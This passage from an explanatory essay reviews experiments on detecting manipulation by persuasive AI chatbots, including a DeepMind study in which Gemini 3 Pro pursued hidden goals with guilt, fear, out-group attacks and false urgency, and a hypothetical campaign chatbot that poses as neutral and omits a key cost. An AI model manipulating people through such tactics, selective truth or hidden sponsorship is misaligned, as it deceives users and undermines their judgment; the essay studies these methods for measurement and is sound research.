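Only the No Facts version was clearly weaker than the baseline, by 7.2 points after adjustment (2.8 to 11.4). Some of the 3.8-point drop in belief with No Facts may not be due to persuasion. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Subtracting 1.4 points from both effects leaves about 2.4 points for No Facts and 9.5 for the baseline, so the AI was roughly three-quarters less effective when it couldn't use evidence or reasoning.

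If removing an ingredient, such as evidence or a friendly manner, weakens the effect, then the full effect depended on that ingredient. An ingredient whose removal changes nothing might still work under other conditions. Suppose evidence and a friendly manner can each reduce belief by 10 points, and using both reduces it no further. Removing either one would leave the full 10-point reduction, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Costello and colleagues didn't remove ingredients in combination, so they can't rule out this kind of overlap among the ingredients that seemed unnecessary.

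In the No Facts version, the AI also told more stories and appealed more to feelings, and 91% of its first messages asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. These appeals may have annoyed people and caused some of the loss in persuasion. The Just-the-Facts version came closer to changing only one thing, because the AI used about as much evidence as in the baseline but made much less effort to build rapport. Persuasion didn't detectably fall, although the experiment could reliably detect only a loss of at least 6 or 7 points.

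The Concise version casts doubt on the idea that AI persuades by making many claims. It made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. In the 2025 British experiments, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 percentage points more persuasion, which would predict that the Concise version was about 2.6 points less persuasive. The interval for its effect runs from 1.5 points weaker than the baseline to 6.9 points stronger, which excludes a loss that large. The British estimate came from policy questions, so it may not apply to conspiracy theories. But the result suggests that when people have given specific reasons for a belief, answering those reasons matters more than the number of claims. In the second experiment, a single written message that answered the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

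If evidence is what persuades people, those who like to revise their beliefs in light of evidence should change their views more. Costello and colleagues checked this with data from an earlier experiment. The AI's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of open-mindedness, but participants described their thinking style about 12 days after the conversation, and one of the two statistical analyses barely favoured a link. The prediction is worth testing again with the questions about thinking style asked before the conversation.

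The content test doesn't distinguish real evidence from fake evidence. A chatbot that relied on the imaginary hospital study would also lose most of its effect if it had to avoid factual claims, and so might one that invented documents to support a conspiracy theory. Researchers could address this by adding a version in which the chatbot can use only claims they have checked in advance. Any remaining persuasion could not depend on false statements, though it might still depend on misleading omissions.

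### Process

The first three tests mostly concern claims and how people respond to them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also counts tactics that bypass a person's reasoning. For the paper, Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Each experiment covered one country and one of three subjects. In the policy experiments, people considered a proposal such as a reform of farm subsidies. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictional food supplements. Everyone gave a view from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, gave a view again, and then had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

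The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three ways of learning more:

- a conversation with the model, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics;
- a conversation with the model, which had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation;
- a set of cards, which also favoured one side.

For the policy conversations, another model then checked every reply for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't.

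Even at the lower rate, manipulative tactics could appear in many conversations, because people had to exchange at least five messages with the model. If tactics appeared independently in each reply, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be 1 − 0.912⁵, or about 37%. For a model instructed to manipulate, the chance would be 84%.

The extra tactics didn't reliably make the model more effective. On policy, both versions of the model outperformed the cards on three of the four measures of belief and behaviour, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. The manipulative version did better on some measures in the other subjects. It more often strengthened people's existing preferences in finance and more often reversed them in health.

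People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it attacked an out-group or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. The researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made, so some of these results may be due to chance. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A model might appeal to guilt only after someone had refused to change their mind, in which case guilt would be associated with less belief change even if it had no effect. To learn whether a tactic works, researchers would need to assign it at random.

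Results from one country may not apply to another. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the differences in belief and action were sometimes in opposite directions. On public policy, for instance, Indian participants were more willing to act even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

Judges who count tactics can mistake a relevant warning for manipulation. "The consultation closes on Friday" is false urgency only if it closes later, so they need to know the date. The eight tactics also leave out flattery and invented evidence, so a chatbot that calmly cited the imaginary hospital study might be scored as free of manipulation.

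### Knowledge

People should know more after informed persuasion. Luettgau and colleagues found that people learned as much about politics from AI conversations as from their own web searches (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2026, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues). Web search is a sensible comparison because many people would otherwise have used it. This is reassuring about chatbots as a source of political information, but a chatbot promoting one side may choose different facts.

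Researchers have to test what people know instead of asking whether they learned anything. In the 2026 contest between AI and expert humans, people's feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

The choice of quiz questions can also determine the result. Suppose residents of the road-charge town rate from 0 to 100 how likely various statements are to be true, before and after talking to a chatbot that supports the charge.

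| Kind of statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True, favours the charge | 50 | 80 |
| True, counts against the charge | 50 | 40 |
| False, favours the charge | 30 | 50 |
| False, counts against the charge | 30 | 20 |

A quiz with only the first kind of statement would show a gain of 30 points. With all four kinds, average belief rises from 50 to 60 for true statements and from 30 to 35 for false ones, so the gap between them grows by only 5 points. Average belief in statements that favour the charge rises by 25 points, while belief in statements against it falls by 10. These residents have learned a little about the charge, but mostly they have become more inclined to believe statements that favour it, whether true or false.

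Knowing particular facts is also different from being able to judge new claims. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. A chatbot argued against their wrong answers and reinforced their right ones. Their accuracy improved by 21% with the chatbot's help, but when they judged new items without it in week 4, their accuracy was 15.3% lower than at the start. The size of the decline is uncertain because the sample was small and each test included only four new items. Still, the chatbot corrected people's beliefs about particular stories without improving their ability to judge new ones.

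That doesn't make the chatbot manipulative. A patient may follow a doctor's sound advice without learning any medicine, and the doctor has done nothing wrong. A knowledge test that required lasting skill would wrongly count a lot of honest help as manipulation.

### Using the tests together

Because the tests have different blind spots, one experiment should include all of them. A workable version has seven steps:

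1. Randomly assign people to the chatbot, a human advocate, their own web search or a neutral chat.
2. Within the chatbot group, randomly decide whether people learn its sponsor, aim and instructions. Separately, randomly decide whether it may use any claims, only claims that researchers have checked in advance, or no factual claims.
3. Check every claim automatically, and have people recheck a random sample without knowing where each claim came from. The sample should include claims that the automated checker passed, so that the researchers can report both kinds of error.
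4. Count manipulative tactics, and give the judges the facts they need to recognise a genuine warning or deadline.
5. Test knowledge with true and false statements that favour each side.
6. After measuring attitudes, show everyone the most important facts that the chatbot left out, and measure attitudes again.
7. Before collecting data, publish which results would count as evidence of manipulation.

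The second step creates six chatbot groups, three on each side of the disclosure comparison. Detecting an average disclosure effect of 2 points would still take 883 people on each side, as in the earlier two-group calculation, or about 294 in each group. Testing whether the effect differs by kind of claim would take many more.

The tests can give conflicting results, as a hypothetical example shows. A campaign runs a chatbot that introduces itself to residents as "a guide to the road charge". The chatbot raises average support to 60, compared with 50 after a neutral chat.

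| Test | Result | Sign of manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% of claims are true | No |
| Content | The 10-point effect stays at 10 with pre-checked claims and falls to 2 without facts | No |
| Process | Manipulative tactics appear in 1% of replies | No |
| Disclosure | The effect falls to 5 points when people learn who runs the chatbot | Possibly |
| Knowledge | Residents learn that traffic fell, but fewer know that shift workers would pay £5 a day | Yes |
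| Omitted facts | The effect falls to 4 points after everyone reads about the cost to shift workers | Yes |

Each test checks for a different fault, so a good result on one can't cancel a bad result on another. Counting passes and failures would give a tie or a narrow win for the chatbot, but that wouldn't rule out manipulation. The results would all make sense if the chatbot told the truth selectively while posing as neutral. It didn't need to lie or play on anyone's fears, because residents trusted it to mention the main drawback.

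The disclosure result would be weak evidence on its own, since residents might discount anything a campaign told them. The last test doesn't depend on the sponsor's name. After reading about the cost, people who talked to the chatbot drop from 60 to 52, and those who had the neutral chat drop from 50 to 48. The difference between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 4, so about 6 points of the chatbot's effect depended on residents not knowing what shift workers would pay. The campaign could probably keep the other 4 points even if the chatbot mentioned the cost itself.
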